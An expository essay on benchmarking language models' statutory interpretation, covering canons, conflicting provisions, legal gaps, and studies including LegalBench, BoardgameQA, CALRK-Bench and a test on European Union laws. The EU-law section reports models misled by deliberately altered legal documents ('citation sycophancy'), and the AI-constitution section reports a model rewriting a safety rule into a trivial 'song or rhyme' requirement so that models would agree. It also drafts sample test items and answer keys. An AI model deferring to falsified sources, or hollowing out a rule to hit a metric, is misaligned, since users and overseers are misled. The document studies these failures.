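The answer key for a question like Lockhart's should therefore usually contain two readings, with the reasons for each. Listing only the majority's reading would penalize a model for agreeing with Kagan, while accepting any answer that cites a canon would allow the claim that the phrase describes only the first crime, which no judge defended. The key can require a single answer if the question specifies the canon or if the competing canons agree. In the second case, it can also mark down a model that hedges.

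### Recognizing a canon in someone else's argument

Some tests ask a model to identify the canon a court has used. *LegalBench* gives the model paragraphs from US appeals court opinions and asks whether the court is applying a particular textual tool, such as the rule that words have their plain meaning. One of its excerpts contains the phrase "plain meaning", so in that case a model could recognize the tool without following the argument.

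In *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, Ringe (2026) set a harder version of this task, using 28 decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court. In German legal theory, the classical canons are four broad kinds of argument: from a provision's wording, from its context, from what the legislature intended, and from the structure and principles of the field it regulates. Four models averaged F1 scores of 70 to 79 out of 100 across seven yes-or-no tasks, including recognizing each canon. They usually recognized arguments from wording best and arguments from context worst.

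In one of Ringe's examples, a court uses section 46 of the electoral act as context for interpreting section 37. One sentence quotes the word "redetermination" from section 46, so on its own it looks like an argument about the wording of section 46. The sentence before it shows that the court is interpreting section 37.

Ringe deliberately does not judge whether the court used each canon soundly. A model with a high score would be useful for studying how judges argue, but the score would not show that the model could apply the same canons to a new statute.

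### Five models and an AI constitution

The study by He and colleagues comes closer to testing application, because they gave models a canon and asked for a decision. They took 56 rules from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and rephrased each as a command, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged, yes or no, whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

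The researchers wrote 12 interpretive strategies for the models to follow. One was a narrow reading based on textualism and another a broad reading based on purposivism. They adapted the other ten from canons in *Reading Law*, including *expressio unius* and the rule that a specific provision prevails over a general one.

They measured disagreement by entropy. If *P*(*y*) is the share of models that give the answer *y*, the entropy for one conversation is

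*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*).

When all five models agree, *D* is 0. When four say yes and one says no, *D* = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, which is about 0.72. A three-to-two split gives 0.97. The researchers averaged these values over all the conversations to get a score for each rule.

Without any strategy, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. The models disagreed most often about a rule that a response must clearly recognize a right to equality and fair treatment. They disagreed about it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81, which implies that the panel split three to two in roughly half of all conversations.

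He and colleagues also looked for each model's default way of reading. They took the conversations in which the narrow and broad strategies led a model to opposite answers, and checked which answer it gave without a strategy. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, though most read a few rules narrowly, such as one against offending non-western cultural traditions. A test that doesn't specify a method of interpretation may therefore partly measure the model's default.

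The researchers then tried all 12 strategies on the five rules with the most disagreement.

| Rule | Entropy with no strategy | Lowest with a strategy | Highest with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 (*expressio unius*) | 0.79 (narrow reading) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (give every word effect) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (*expressio unius*) | 0.67 (add nothing to the text) |
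| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad reading; make the parts compatible) | 0.55 (*expressio unius*) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (make the parts compatible) | 0.57 (same word, same meaning) |

The middle column overstates the typical improvement because it shows the best of 12 attempts. Averaged over all the strategies, entropy for the equality rule fell from 0.81 to about 0.71. No strategy was best for every rule. *Expressio unius*, for example, helped most with two rules but least with another. Some strategies also created disagreement in conversations where the models had previously agreed. When the researchers subtracted that new disagreement, only one strategy still helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

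Five models that answered "no" to everything would have a perfect entropy of 0, whether or not they were right. In a second experiment in the same study, a model repeatedly rewrote rules so that different interpretations would lead to the same judgment. It turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that each response include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". People can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but almost everyone who compared the two versions judged that the meaning had changed significantly.

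It is also doubtful whether the models always applied the canons they received. *Expressio unius* applies when drafters list some things and leave out others. The rule about flexibility and human control contains two requirements but no obvious list of that kind, yet the canon reduced disagreement about it more than any other strategy did. The instruction may only have made the models stricter or more lenient. They gave no reasons for their answers, so the drop in entropy is not enough to establish whether they applied the canon.

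### Changing the canon and keeping the text

A test writer can check for this with canon-contrast items, in which a model interprets the same provision under two different canons. The model's answer should change only where the canons lead to different results. In this example, the provision is "The owner must register any portle or frestes that is zorven", and the question is whether Ana must register what she owns.

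| Ana owns | Last antecedent | Series qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| A zorven portle | Yes | Yes |
| A portle that is not zorven | Yes | No |
| A zorven frestes | Yes | Yes |
| A frestes that is not zorven | No | No |

A model that ignores the instruction and always applies the last-antecedent rule will get seven of the eight answers right, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. A better measure is how often the model gets both answers right about the portle that is not zorven, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. A second measure should be how often the model's answer changes in the other three rows, where it should stay the same.

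To detect a model that has only become more lenient, the test writer can turn the duty into a benefit: "The owner of any portle or frestes that is zorven pays no fee." Under the series qualifier, Ana did not have to register her ordinary portle, but now she has to pay the fee. A model that applies the canon will follow it in both versions, while one that always favors Ana will get one of them wrong. The instruction can also specify *ejusdem generis*, which does not apply to this sentence because no general words follow the list. The model should then answer as it does with no canon.

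An instruction to apply lenity must be worded more carefully. If failing to register is a crime and the question already specifies the last-antecedent rule, no doubt remains for lenity to resolve. Lenity excuses Ana only when the instruction leaves the choice of reading open and requires the model to resolve doubts in the owner's favour.

Testing word-association canons requires a provision with ordinary words, such as the earlier one that lets "canoes, kayaks, rowing boats and other vessels" enter free. It can be read under *ejusdem generis* or under another canon from *Reading Law*, that general terms have their full general meaning. Neither canon lets a bicycle enter free, and only the second lets a car ferry enter free. A sailing dinghy raises the same problem as the fish in *Yates*, because it belongs with the canoes if the class is small boats, but not if the class is boats that people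 row or paddle. Under *ejusdem generis*, the answer key should therefore accept either answer about the dinghy, as long as the response gives the class chosen and the reason for choosing it.

A test writer can check whether a model can choose a canon itself by using a minimal pair based on Kagan's exception. One law requires owners to register "any canoe, raft or motorboat longer than six metres", and the other "any dog, fishing rod licence or motorboat longer than six metres". Under the first law, the model should explain that the length limit may or may not apply to canoes, so whether Ana must register her four-metre canoe depends on which reading a court adopts. Under the second, Ana must register her terrier, because it makes no sense to apply the length limit to dogs and licences.

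## Provisions that conflict

Canons help a reader choose between possible meanings of one provision. Two provisions can also cause trouble together, even when each is perfectly clear. Suppose a harbour has these rules:

> Section 8 (2015). A fishing boat must show only a green light at night.
>
> Section 21 (2024). A boat must show only a white light at night.

Ana owns a fishing boat. Two sections set incompatible rules about which light she must show, so she breaks one of them whichever light she chooses. This is a norm conflict, and reading the word "boat" more closely does not resolve it.

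### Real and apparent conflicts

Without the word "only", Ana could obey both rules by showing two lights. The conflict would also disappear if section 8 applied inside the harbour and section 21 outside it. In both cases the conflict is apparent rather than real, and a reader can resolve it by working out what each provision requires and where and when it applies. A model that reports a conflict in such cases has misread the law, just as a model that misses a real conflict has.

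Suppose instead that a single section required every boat to show only a white light, "except that a fishing boat must show only a green one". The exception takes fishing boats out of the general rule, so Ana needs no further rule to know that she must show a green light.

Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, gives the example of a shop worker who must come in every weekday but may take a day off if he has requested it. Joyce treats the permission as overriding the duty, so it works like an exception. The worker must also answer the phone immediately when a customer calls, and serve customers at the till between 10 and 11. He can obey both rules unless a customer calls during that hour. A test writer therefore has to check the facts as well as the rules before calling something a conflict.

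### Three priority rules

Lawyers traditionally resolve conflicts with three priority rules, which have Latin names:

- ***Lex superior***: the rule from the higher source prevails, so a constitution overrides a statute.
- ***Lex posterior***: the later rule prevails over the earlier one.
- ***Lex specialis***: the more specific rule prevails over the more general one. Joyce borrows an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which one rule of etiquette forbids eating with your fingers and another requires it for asparagus. A guest with a plate of asparagus should follow the second.

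The same council passed both rules about lights, so Ana cannot use rank to choose between them. Section 21 is later, which favours white, but Section 8 is more specific, which favours green.

Green is probably the better answer. Linna and Linna state that a later law prevails only where the two laws have identical scope, and section 21 covers many boats that section 8 does not. Under an old maxim, a later general law also does not repeal an earlier specific one. The council was certainly thinking of fishing boats in 2015, but it may not have been when it wrote a rule for all boats in 2024. This is only a presumption, though, and the case for white would be strong if the 2024 law's stated purpose were to give every boat the same light.

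The rule that the more specific law prevails can also be hard to apply. Linna and Linna point out that legislators often save words by letting a special law borrow parts of a general one, sometimes with modifications or only "where applicable". A reader then can't pick one law and ignore the other.

Preferring the higher authority and preferring the later one can also give different results. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that encodes parts of the Italian Criminal Code together with lessons from past judgments. The paper reports two rulings on whether cervicalgia (neck pain) is an illness. Italy's Court of Cassation held in 2008 that it was, and a lower court in Bari held in 2022 that it was merely pain. If it is an illness, someone who causes it can be guilty of the crime of personal injury.

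Many lawyers would side with the higher court. The case for following the higher authority is even clearer with legislation, because otherwise a town could undo a national statute by passing a by-law the next day. But in Italy, past judgments are only suggestions and do not become part of the code. Dovier and colleagues concluded that the priority rules did not settle the conflict, and had their program report a contradiction.

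### What a statute generator has to add

The statute about Emma and the infarbers could never produce a case like Ana's. If every term in the statute applied to Emma at once, each rule of the form "A implies B" would hold because B would be true, and the fact that she is an artion would also hold. The rules and facts can therefore all be true together, so they are consistent. The same argument works for a definition tree of any width and depth, as long as no rule can conclude that something is *not* so.

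To create a conflict, a generator needs two conclusions it treats as incompatible and facts that lead to both. For example, it could add the rules "every infarber must register" and "no artion may register". Emma is an artion and therefore an infarber, so she must register but is also forbidden to.

The generator can give each provision a rank and a date at random. Specificity takes more care because it depends on how the conditions of the two provisions are related. One provision is more specific than another if the definitions guarantee that everyone it covers is also covered by the other, but not vice versa. The definition tree contains this information. For example, every artion is an infarber but not the reverse, so a rule about artions is more specific than a rule about infarbers. A rule about artions and a rule about packles conflict only for someone who is both, and neither rule is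 more specific.

For any conflicting pair, each of the three priority rules can favour the first provision, the second or neither, which makes 3³ = 27 combinations. In 14 of them, at least one priority rule applies and all those that apply agree. In 12, at least two disagree, as they do about Ana's light. In the remaining one, none applies. If the statute also orders the priority rules, for example rank first, then specificity, then date, it settles every combination except the one in which none applies.

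### A program that reports a contradiction

XAI-LAW uses answer set programming, in which a program returns "answer sets". Each is a set of conclusions that are consistent with one another and follow from the program's rules. A program can have one answer set, several or none. If Dovier and colleagues had told theirs that nothing can be both an illness and mere pain, a case of neck pain that triggered both rulings would have had no answer set at all. They instead let both conclusions stand and added a rule to flag the clash:

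`contradiction("not illness", "illness", I) :- only_pain(I), illness(I).`

The symbol ":-" means "if", so the program reports a contradiction about a condition *I* if *I* is only pain and also an illness.

XAI-LAW treats vagueness differently. Under Italian law, the line between robbery and theft by snatching can depend on how closely the stolen object was attached to the victim's body, which nobody can measure objectively. The program therefore produces a separate answer set for each possible degree of attachment. An answer key built this way could distinguish vagueness from conflict. A vague word would produce several answer sets, each with its own outcome, while a conflict would produce one answer set containing both outcomes and a flag.

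Dovier and colleagues came across the contradictions while encoding the law by hand. A statute generator would not have to find them, because it would know which of its conclusions were incompatible. For the harbour rules, it could write:

`conflict(B) :- only_green(B), only_white(B).`

`unresolved(B) :- conflict(B), not settled(B).`

Like Prolog, the program treats "settled(B)" as false when it cannot derive it. Each priority rule in the statute would provide a way to derive it. If no priority rule applies to a conflict, the program returns "unresolved", an entry that never appears in the answer key for a fully specified statute.

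### Conflicts in rule puzzles

Researchers have generated puzzles with some of these features for years, though not as tests of law. *ProofWriter* (2020) uses short sets of facts and rules in English, generated from logic programs. A statement is either true or false in its closed-world setting, but can also be unknown in its open-world setting, where the answer to Emma's question about section 1001(b) would be "unknown" instead of "no". But ProofWriter's rules never contradict one another.

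*BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains puzzles with contradictory rules and a list of which rules take priority. In one puzzle, the frog has $81, the lion has $48 and the dog has $3. Under Rule 1, the frog builds a power plant near the cat's fields if it has more money than the lion and the dog combined. Under Rule 2, which has priority, anyone who attacks those fields does not build a power plant there. Nothing shows that the frog attacks the fields, so Rule 1 applies and the statement that the frog builds the plant is labelled "proved". The other possible labels are "disproved" and "unknown".

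The generator works backwards from the question. It picks a rule that would give the answer, adds a conflicting rule with a chosen probability, and repeats this for the facts the first rule depends on. To make an "unknown" puzzle, it alters a solved one until a logic program can no longer derive an answer.

Guessing would score about 33%. The language models of the time did poorly when given only a few worked examples. Models trained further on the puzzles did reasonably well on one-step problems but much worse on two- and three-step problems. All the models did worse as the probability of a conflict rose from 0 to 80%, and they often gave a wrong proof for a correct label.

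Newer models have improved, though unevenly. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) includes a version with longer chains of reasoning. DeepSeek R1 scored 75.5% on it, OpenAI's o3-mini 53.0% and GPT-4o 41.0%, although o3-mini did far better than R1 on the benchmark as a whole. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show the limit of what current models can do.

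BoardgameQA shows that a program can generate thousands of conflicts between rules and compute the answers. But it leaves out most of the difficulty of legal reading. It tells the model which of two rules has priority, so the model never has to compare their dates or ranks, or work out which is more specific. BoardgameQA also assumes that the stated priorities resolve every conflict. The answer "unknown" therefore means only that the rules give no answer, and a model could get every puzzle right without ever reporting an unresolved conflict.

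### European laws that change one another

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle relations between real laws. A language model wrote 1,127 four-option multiple-choice questions about 880 pairs of linked documents from EUR-Lex, the European Union's official legal database. The documents date from 1953 to 2025, and the questions cover seven relations, with 161 questions for each.

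| Relation | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| Repeals | Whether the later act replaces all of the earlier one or only part |
| Implicitly repeals | That a later act replaces an earlier one without saying so, for example by setting a new threshold |
| Renders obsolete | Which act is no longer part of the law in force |
| Extends validity | Whether an extended act still had force on a boundary date |
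| Extends application | Whether an extended scheme still applies, given its deadlines |
| Completes | How a new provision combines with a condition in the older act |
| Corrects | Which wording counts after an official correction |

Each model answered the questions without the documents, then with genuine documents, and then with altered ones. Gemini 3 Flash had altered the documents to point readers towards a wrong answer while keeping the style of an official text. The pressure on the model came from the document's apparent authority, not from a user insisting on an answer. The prompt told models to use the texts when they were "relevant and reliable" and to watch for misleading details.

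| Model | No documents | Genuine documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

When given altered documents, every model except Llama did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Molfetta and colleagues call this citation sycophancy, meaning that models defer to anything that looks like an authoritative source. They argue that larger models are more prone to it because they are better at rationalizing false information.

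A less worrying explanation for at least part of the result is that the models were reading the documents. In one question about implicit repeal, the alteration changed a threshold from 2,800 to 2,900 million ECU (the European currency unit that preceded the euro). A model could reject the new figure only by remembering the real one or guessing that something was wrong. Tests that edit a statute to separate reading from memory would count the new figure as correct. The three models that did best with genuine documents also had the three lowest scores with altered ones, as one would expect if they read the most closely.

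Other alterations left text that the model could use to reach the right answer. One question asks which rules governed catches of two fish, saithe and herring, on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the rules for saithe, while herring remained under an older one. The altered version added language that seemed to cover all fishing and moved the herring provisions to a less obvious place. A careful reader could still find them and argue that a specific rule for herring prevails over the general language. A model that missed this made a real mistake. The overall score combines such mistakes with cases where the model correctly applied a false text.

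Molfetta and colleagues are right that this matters in practice, since a lawyer whose search tool returns a corrupted statute would want a warning. A better test of whether a model gives that warning would let it report the suspicious passage instead of making it choose one of four answers.

Two of their other conclusions look weaker in the detailed results. They describe implicit repeal as especially difficult, but with genuine documents six of the seven models did at least as well on implicit repeals as on express ones. They also conclude that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine. This was true of the two GPT-OSS models, which scored above 50% on medical questions with altered background material, but four of the other five models scored lower on the medical questions than on the legal ones.

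The scores on genuine documents are good evidence that even some fairly small models from 2025 could work out how one law changes another when they had both texts. The scores do not show what a model would do if the texts did not resolve a conflict, because every question has one correct answer.

### Three versions of one conflict

To test that, a writer can keep the same conflict and vary only what the law provides for resolving it. Take an Act with two sections, both passed by the same council on the same day:

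> Section 1. A fishing boat must show only a green light at night.
>
> Section 2. A boat longer than six metres must show only a white light at night.

Ana's fishing boat is eight metres long. The model has to say which light she must show under each version.

| Version | Change to the Act | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Priority rule stated | Add "Section 3. If two sections conflict, the one with the higher number prevails." | White |
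| Priority rule inferred | Delete "longer than six metres" from section 2 | Green |
| Priority rule absent | None | The sections conflict, and the Act does not say which prevails |

In the second version, the reader has to notice that section 1 is now more specific. Green is hard to dispute, because section 1 would never have any effect if section 2 also governed fishing boats.

The absent version needs the most care. If it simply used the 2015 and 2024 harbour rules without any mention of priority, a reader could still apply the traditional maxim and answer green with good reason. Its two sections therefore have the same rank and date, and neither is more specific, because some fishing boats are short and some long boats do not fish. The Act should also contain no statement of purpose that favours one colour. It should contain no criminal penalty either, because a penalty might lead a reader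 to excuse Ana under the rule of lenity.

Two other boats serve as controls. In all three versions, a four-metre fishing boat must show green and an eight-metre yacht must show white. A model that reports a conflict whenever two colours appear will get both wrong. Only one of the nine questions about the three boats should be answered by reporting an unresolved conflict.

The writer can also swap the two sections and renumber them. Ana's answer should then change from white to green in the stated version and stay the same in the other two. If a model picks a colour in the absent version and the swap changes its choice, the model is probably following whichever section comes last.

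These items would work with made-up terms, unlike items that test the word-association canons, because the definitions and the priority rule contain everything the reader needs. A program could therefore generate them in large numbers.

For the absent version, a reply should count as correct if it identifies both sections, explains that Ana cannot obey both, and states that the Act does not rank them. Stating only that the law is unclear is not enough. The reply may also suggest how a court might choose between the sections, as long as it does not claim that the Act requires that choice.

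## Recognizing that the text gives no answer

A model may write that "the law is unclear" because of an unresolved conflict between rules, the lack of any rule for the case, a missing fact, or a vague word. The person asking needs to do something different in each situation. For example, measuring Ana's boat can supply a missing fact, but it won't help if the law has no rule for her case.

### Five situations and the right reply to each

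| Situation | Example | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Owners must register boats longer than six metres, and the question does not give the length of Ana's boat | She must register it if it is longer than six metres, and not otherwise |
| A provision is missing from the prompt | Owners must pay "the fee in section 9", and the prompt stops at section 5 | Ask for section 9 |
| The text is contestable | Ravi's houseboat stands on concrete blocks, and the Act covers "boats" | Set out both readings and what each depends on |
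| Provisions conflict | One section requires only a green light and another only a white one, and nothing ranks them | Identify both sections and explain that Ana cannot obey both |
| The law is silent | The Act deals with stolen boats that people buy unknowingly, but has no rule for those they unknowingly receive as gifts | Say that the Act has no rule for such gifts |

A court often has to decide without the missing fact. Linna and Linna note that legal systems have burden-of-proof rules, many of them unwritten, for deciding a case when the evidence is too weak. Someone advising Ana before any dispute doesn't need these rules and can give her the conditional answer.

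A prompt can look the same whether the law has no rule on a question or the prompt omits the rule. If the prompt contains two sections of an Act and neither covers gifts, another section still might. The test writer therefore has to state whether the text is complete, either with "This is the whole Act, and no other law applies" or with "These are sections 1 and 2 of an Act with twelve sections." Two prompts that differ only in this statement form a minimal pair. A faithful model should report a gap in response to the first and request the other ten sections in response to the second.

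### Cases and solutions

The Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin gave a precise account of silent law in *Normative Systems* (1971). Navarro and Rodríguez (2014), in *Legal Indeterminacy*, describe its main example, which comes from Argentine law. Someone holds land that he obtained from a person who did not own it, and the question is in which circumstances he must give it back to the owner. Here is a version with boats:

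> Section 1. A person who obtained a stolen boat knowing that it was stolen must return it to its owner.
>
> Section 2. A person who bought a stolen boat without knowing that it was stolen may keep it.

These sections make two properties relevant: whether the holder knew of the theft and whether he paid. Each combination of these properties is a case, and the outcome the law attaches to it (here "must return" or "may keep") is its solution.

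| Did the holder know? | Did the holder pay? | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Must return the boat |
| Yes | No | Must return the boat |
| No | Yes | May keep the boat |
| No | No | None |

Suppose a thief steals Ana's boat and gives it as a present to Ravi, who suspects nothing. Ravi's case is in the last row. In a 1999 lecture, Rodríguez defined a gap as a case that the system does not link to any solution. A system is complete when it has no gaps. Ratti and Rodríguez explain in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems* that a system is consistent when it never links the same facts to incompatible results.

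The canon *expressio unius* does not help Ravi or Ana. Section 1 names the people who must return a boat, and Ravi isn't one of them, so perhaps he doesn't have to. But section 2 names the people who may keep one, and he isn't one of those either, so perhaps he does.

With *n* yes-or-no properties there are 2^*n* cases, so a program can list them all and check whether the statute answers each one. A statute generator could start from a complete Act, delete one rule, and record exactly which cases no longer have an answer. None of the tests of clear rules described earlier does this, though it would be a small change.

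A gap is also different from a bad rule. If Ravi had bought the boat in ignorance, and Ana's grandfather had built it by hand, many people would think Ana should get it back, but the Act still lets Ravi keep it. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this an axiological gap, meaning that the law provides a solution but leaves out something the critic thinks should matter. A model that reports that the Act gives no answer here has let its disapproval change its reading, so cases like this make good controls when testing whether a model recognizes real gaps.

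Alchourrón and Bulygin also separate gaps in the law from two problems in applying it to a particular person. One is a gap of knowledge, where nobody may know whether Ravi paid. The other is a gap of recognition, where everyone may know that he swapped an old bicycle for the boat but still doubt whether he "bought" it. Neither problem shows up in the table, because it lists kinds of case and doesn't settle which row Ravi belongs in.

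### How a closure rule turns silence into an answer

The town could fill the gap without mentioning gifts by adding either of these sections:

> Section 3 (first version). A person may keep a boat unless this Act requires them to return it.
>
> Section 3 (second version). A person must return a boat unless this Act permits them to keep it.

Both are closure rules. Each leaves the first three rows of the table unchanged and adds a solution to the fourth, but Ravi keeps the boat under the first version and returns it under the second. Once the town adds either version, "The Act does not settle this" is no longer the right answer, so a model has to look for a closure rule before it reports a gap.

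Verenich, in *The Gaps in Legal Systems*, describes legal systems as closed or open depending on whether they adopt the maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Many people assume that every legal system adopts it. Criminal law usually does, because nobody may be punished for something that no law made a crime. Public officials often follow the reverse rule and may do only what the law authorizes. If an Act does not mention towing boats away, a harbour officer may have no power to tow Ana's, while Ana may be free to tow it herself.

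The maxim seems too obvious to need enacting because "permitted" has two meanings. Ratti and Rodríguez call an action negatively permitted when the system contains no rule against it, and positively permitted when the system contains a rule that allows it. In the negative sense, the maxim means only that what is not forbidden is not forbidden. In the positive sense, it means that a rule allows every action that no rule forbids, which can be false, as it is under the boat Act.

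The Act is consistent about whether Ravi may keep the boat if it does not both forbid him to keep it and have a rule that permits him to. It is complete on this point if it does at least one of these. If it is both consistent and complete, it does exactly one, so "permitted" gives the same answer whether it means "no rule forbids this" or "a rule allows this". Ogleznev, writing on the logic of norms, notes that the two meanings do not always coincide in an open system. A fully specified statute is consistent and complete about every question on the test, so a model that cannot tell the two meanings apart will never lose a mark for it there.

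The distinction matters for computing the answer key as well. If a test writer's Prolog program asks only whether Ravi must return the boat, it will produce "no" merely because it cannot derive a "yes", and the test writer may record that he can keep it. The program has to check both:

`gap(X) :- holder(X), not must_return(X), not may_keep(X).`

### Does the law run out?

The table rests on the assumption that law consists of the rules somebody has laid down. Legal philosophers have argued about that assumption for decades. If it is wrong, it may never be correct to say that a developed legal system gives no answer.

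Hart thought it sometimes is. A judge who decides a case in the penumbra of a rule has to choose, and so makes a little new law. Joseph Raz, who developed Hart's position, held that law consists only of what social sources such as statutes and court decisions establish. As Navarro (2024) reconstructs the argument, a statement that an act is legally obligatory is true because an authority in fact ordered the act. No authority ordered Ravi to return the boat, so nothing makes it true that he must.

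Ronald Dworkin denied that judges run out of law in this way. He argued that law includes the principles that best justify its rules, and that a judge in a hard case has to work out which answer those principles support. He often cited *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court relied on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong.

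To decide Ravi's case, a judge following Dworkin would ask why the Act treats the other three cases as it does. Section 2 may protect buyers because they would otherwise lose their money, in which case Ravi, who paid nothing, should return the boat. Or the Act may protect anyone who is innocent, in which case he should keep it. Both principles fit the other three cases. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin tells the judge to choose the principle that shows the law in its best moral light. He expected ties to be very rare in a mature legal system, where thousands of other decisions bear on the choice. A positivist like Raz can reply that a judge who picks the morally better principle is doing what Hart described.

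Raz accepted that law has gaps where its language is vague or its rules conflict, but not where it is silent. If the law gives no conclusive reason against keeping the boat, he argued, then Ravi is legally permitted to keep it, and nobody needs to enact a closure rule. Bulygin (2002) objects that this begs the question. He argues that completeness requires a stronger kind of permission than the absence of a conclusive reason, and that we can find out whether a legal system is complete only by examining what it contains, so logic alone cannot fill the fourth row. Raz's defenders answer that legal statements are claims about what people have reason to do, and that this makes the closure a truism. The two sides agree about what the boat Act contains but disagree about what to call a case that no rule covers.

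The US Supreme Court case *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a federal fisheries law that lets the government put observers on fishing boats and makes some groups of boats pay for them, but does not mention payment by Atlantic herring boats. A federal agency charged them anyway. The Court abolished a 1984 doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a silent or ambiguous statute. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that every statute has a "single, best meaning", which courts must find for themselves. Justice Kagan, dissenting, argued that the tools of interpretation sometimes fail to settle what a statute means, and that the remaining choice is often one of policy.

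Even so, the majority did not say that every statute answers every question. Roberts accepted that some statutes, on their best reading, leave a choice to an agency, and the Court sent the herring dispute back to the lower courts without deciding who should pay. A model can hold that a statute has one best reading and still report that, on that reading, the statute has no rule for Ravi's case.

The disagreement matters less for a synthetic statute than it does in court. Dworkin thought ties were rare because a mature legal system has so much precedent and principle, and an invented Act of two sections has none. If two principles fit the Act equally well, the case is close to such a tie. A reader could still bring in general principles of justice, so the prompt should be limited to what the Act provides, with any question about how a court ought to decide put separately.

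### Judges who must decide and advisers who need not

Article 4 of the French Civil Code makes a judge liable to prosecution for refusing to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code requires a judge who finds no applicable provision in the statute to follow customary law or, where there is no custom, the rule that he or she would make as a legislator, guided by established doctrine and case law.

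Duties like these do not prove that the law contains an answer to every case. Some lawyers argue that it must, because judges have to decide every case and base every decision on law, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But if the law does have a gap, it follows only that a judge cannot always perform both duties. The Swiss code avoids this conflict by letting the judge make a rule to fill the gap, a provision that would be odd if gaps never occurred.

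A subtler version survives this objection. *Normative Systems* showed that the maxim "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" cannot make every legal order complete. According to *Mind the (Legal) Gap. Completeness and Closure of Normative Systems*, Ruiz Manero and Bayón have since argued that legal systems are complete in another way, because the rules addressed to judges are always complete. On that view, even if the boat Act has no answer for Ravi, the law still determines how the judge should dispose of Ana's claim, for instance by dismissing it if no provision supports it.

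This is why a test has to state the model's role. If the prompt reads "You are the judge, and you must decide", the answer key should accept a decision either way, as long as the reply acknowledges that the Act has no rule for gifts and states the rule it is adopting. A model advising Ravi should instead tell him that the Act does not cover unwitting recipients of gifts, give the argument on each side, and perhaps suggest that he come to terms with Ana. If the prompt leaves out the role, a test writer who marks either reply wrong is guessing which role the model assumed.

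### Korean legal advice with a provision missing

*CALRK-Bench* contains one of the few existing tests of whether a model can recognize that it has not been given enough law to answer a question. The test draws on legal questions from the public, which the Korea Legal Aid Corporation publishes with experts' answers. The researchers collected 205 of these consultations, removed those that relied on court decisions, and kept 22 after further filtering. From these they built 279 multiple-choice questions of three kinds. In 49 (sufficient), the prompt contains every provision the expert relied on. In 107 (partial), it contains only some of them. In 123 (insufficient), it contains none of them, only a related provision that does not answer the question.

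In one example, a retired employee has not received his retirement pay, and his former employer has entered bankruptcy proceedings. He asks whether he has to claim through the bankruptcy or can demand payment at any time. The prompt supplies Article 475 of the bankruptcy statute, under which "estate claims" are payable at any time. This does not settle his question, because the prompt does not include a rule on whether retirement pay is an estate claim. The model has to choose which provision to consult next from four options, one of which is always that no further provision is needed. The right choice here is Article 473, which defines "estate claims".

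The wrong options are hard to dismiss. The researchers took them from provisions that Korean courts had cited alongside the right one, and kept only those that would lead to the opposite conclusion.

| Model | Sufficient | Insufficient | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 88.5% | 75.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97.3% | 75.6% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 100% | 72.1% | 63.6% |
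| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 99.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.3% | 70.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, ordinary version | 32.7% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 87.8% | 71.5% | 65.4% |

Guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 and Gemini almost always recognized when they had enough law, but with a little reasoning they got about a third of the questions that supplied only part of the law wrong. The researchers suggest that a few relevant provisions lead a model to fill in the rest from memorized law, without recognizing that the rest is missing from the prompt.

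They also found that more reasoning tended to lower the partial scores, though this is true only of GPT-5 and Qwen, not of Gemini. Both models' scores on sufficient questions rose as their partial scores fell, Qwen's by 55 percentage points. Some of the change may therefore come from choosing "nothing more is needed" more often, which raises scores on sufficient questions and lowers them on partial ones, even if the models' ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between a model that classifies the law provided as sufficient and one that identifies a gap but picks the wrong provision to fill it.

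To test the memory explanation, the researchers put unrelated Chinese legal questions before the prompt, expecting the extra text to make the model rely less on what it remembered. GPT-5's accuracy on partial questions rose by up to 4.4%, or about five questions out of 107. Adding random strings of characters instead made almost no difference. These results are at most weak evidence, because there were so few questions and many were variations on the same 22 consultations.

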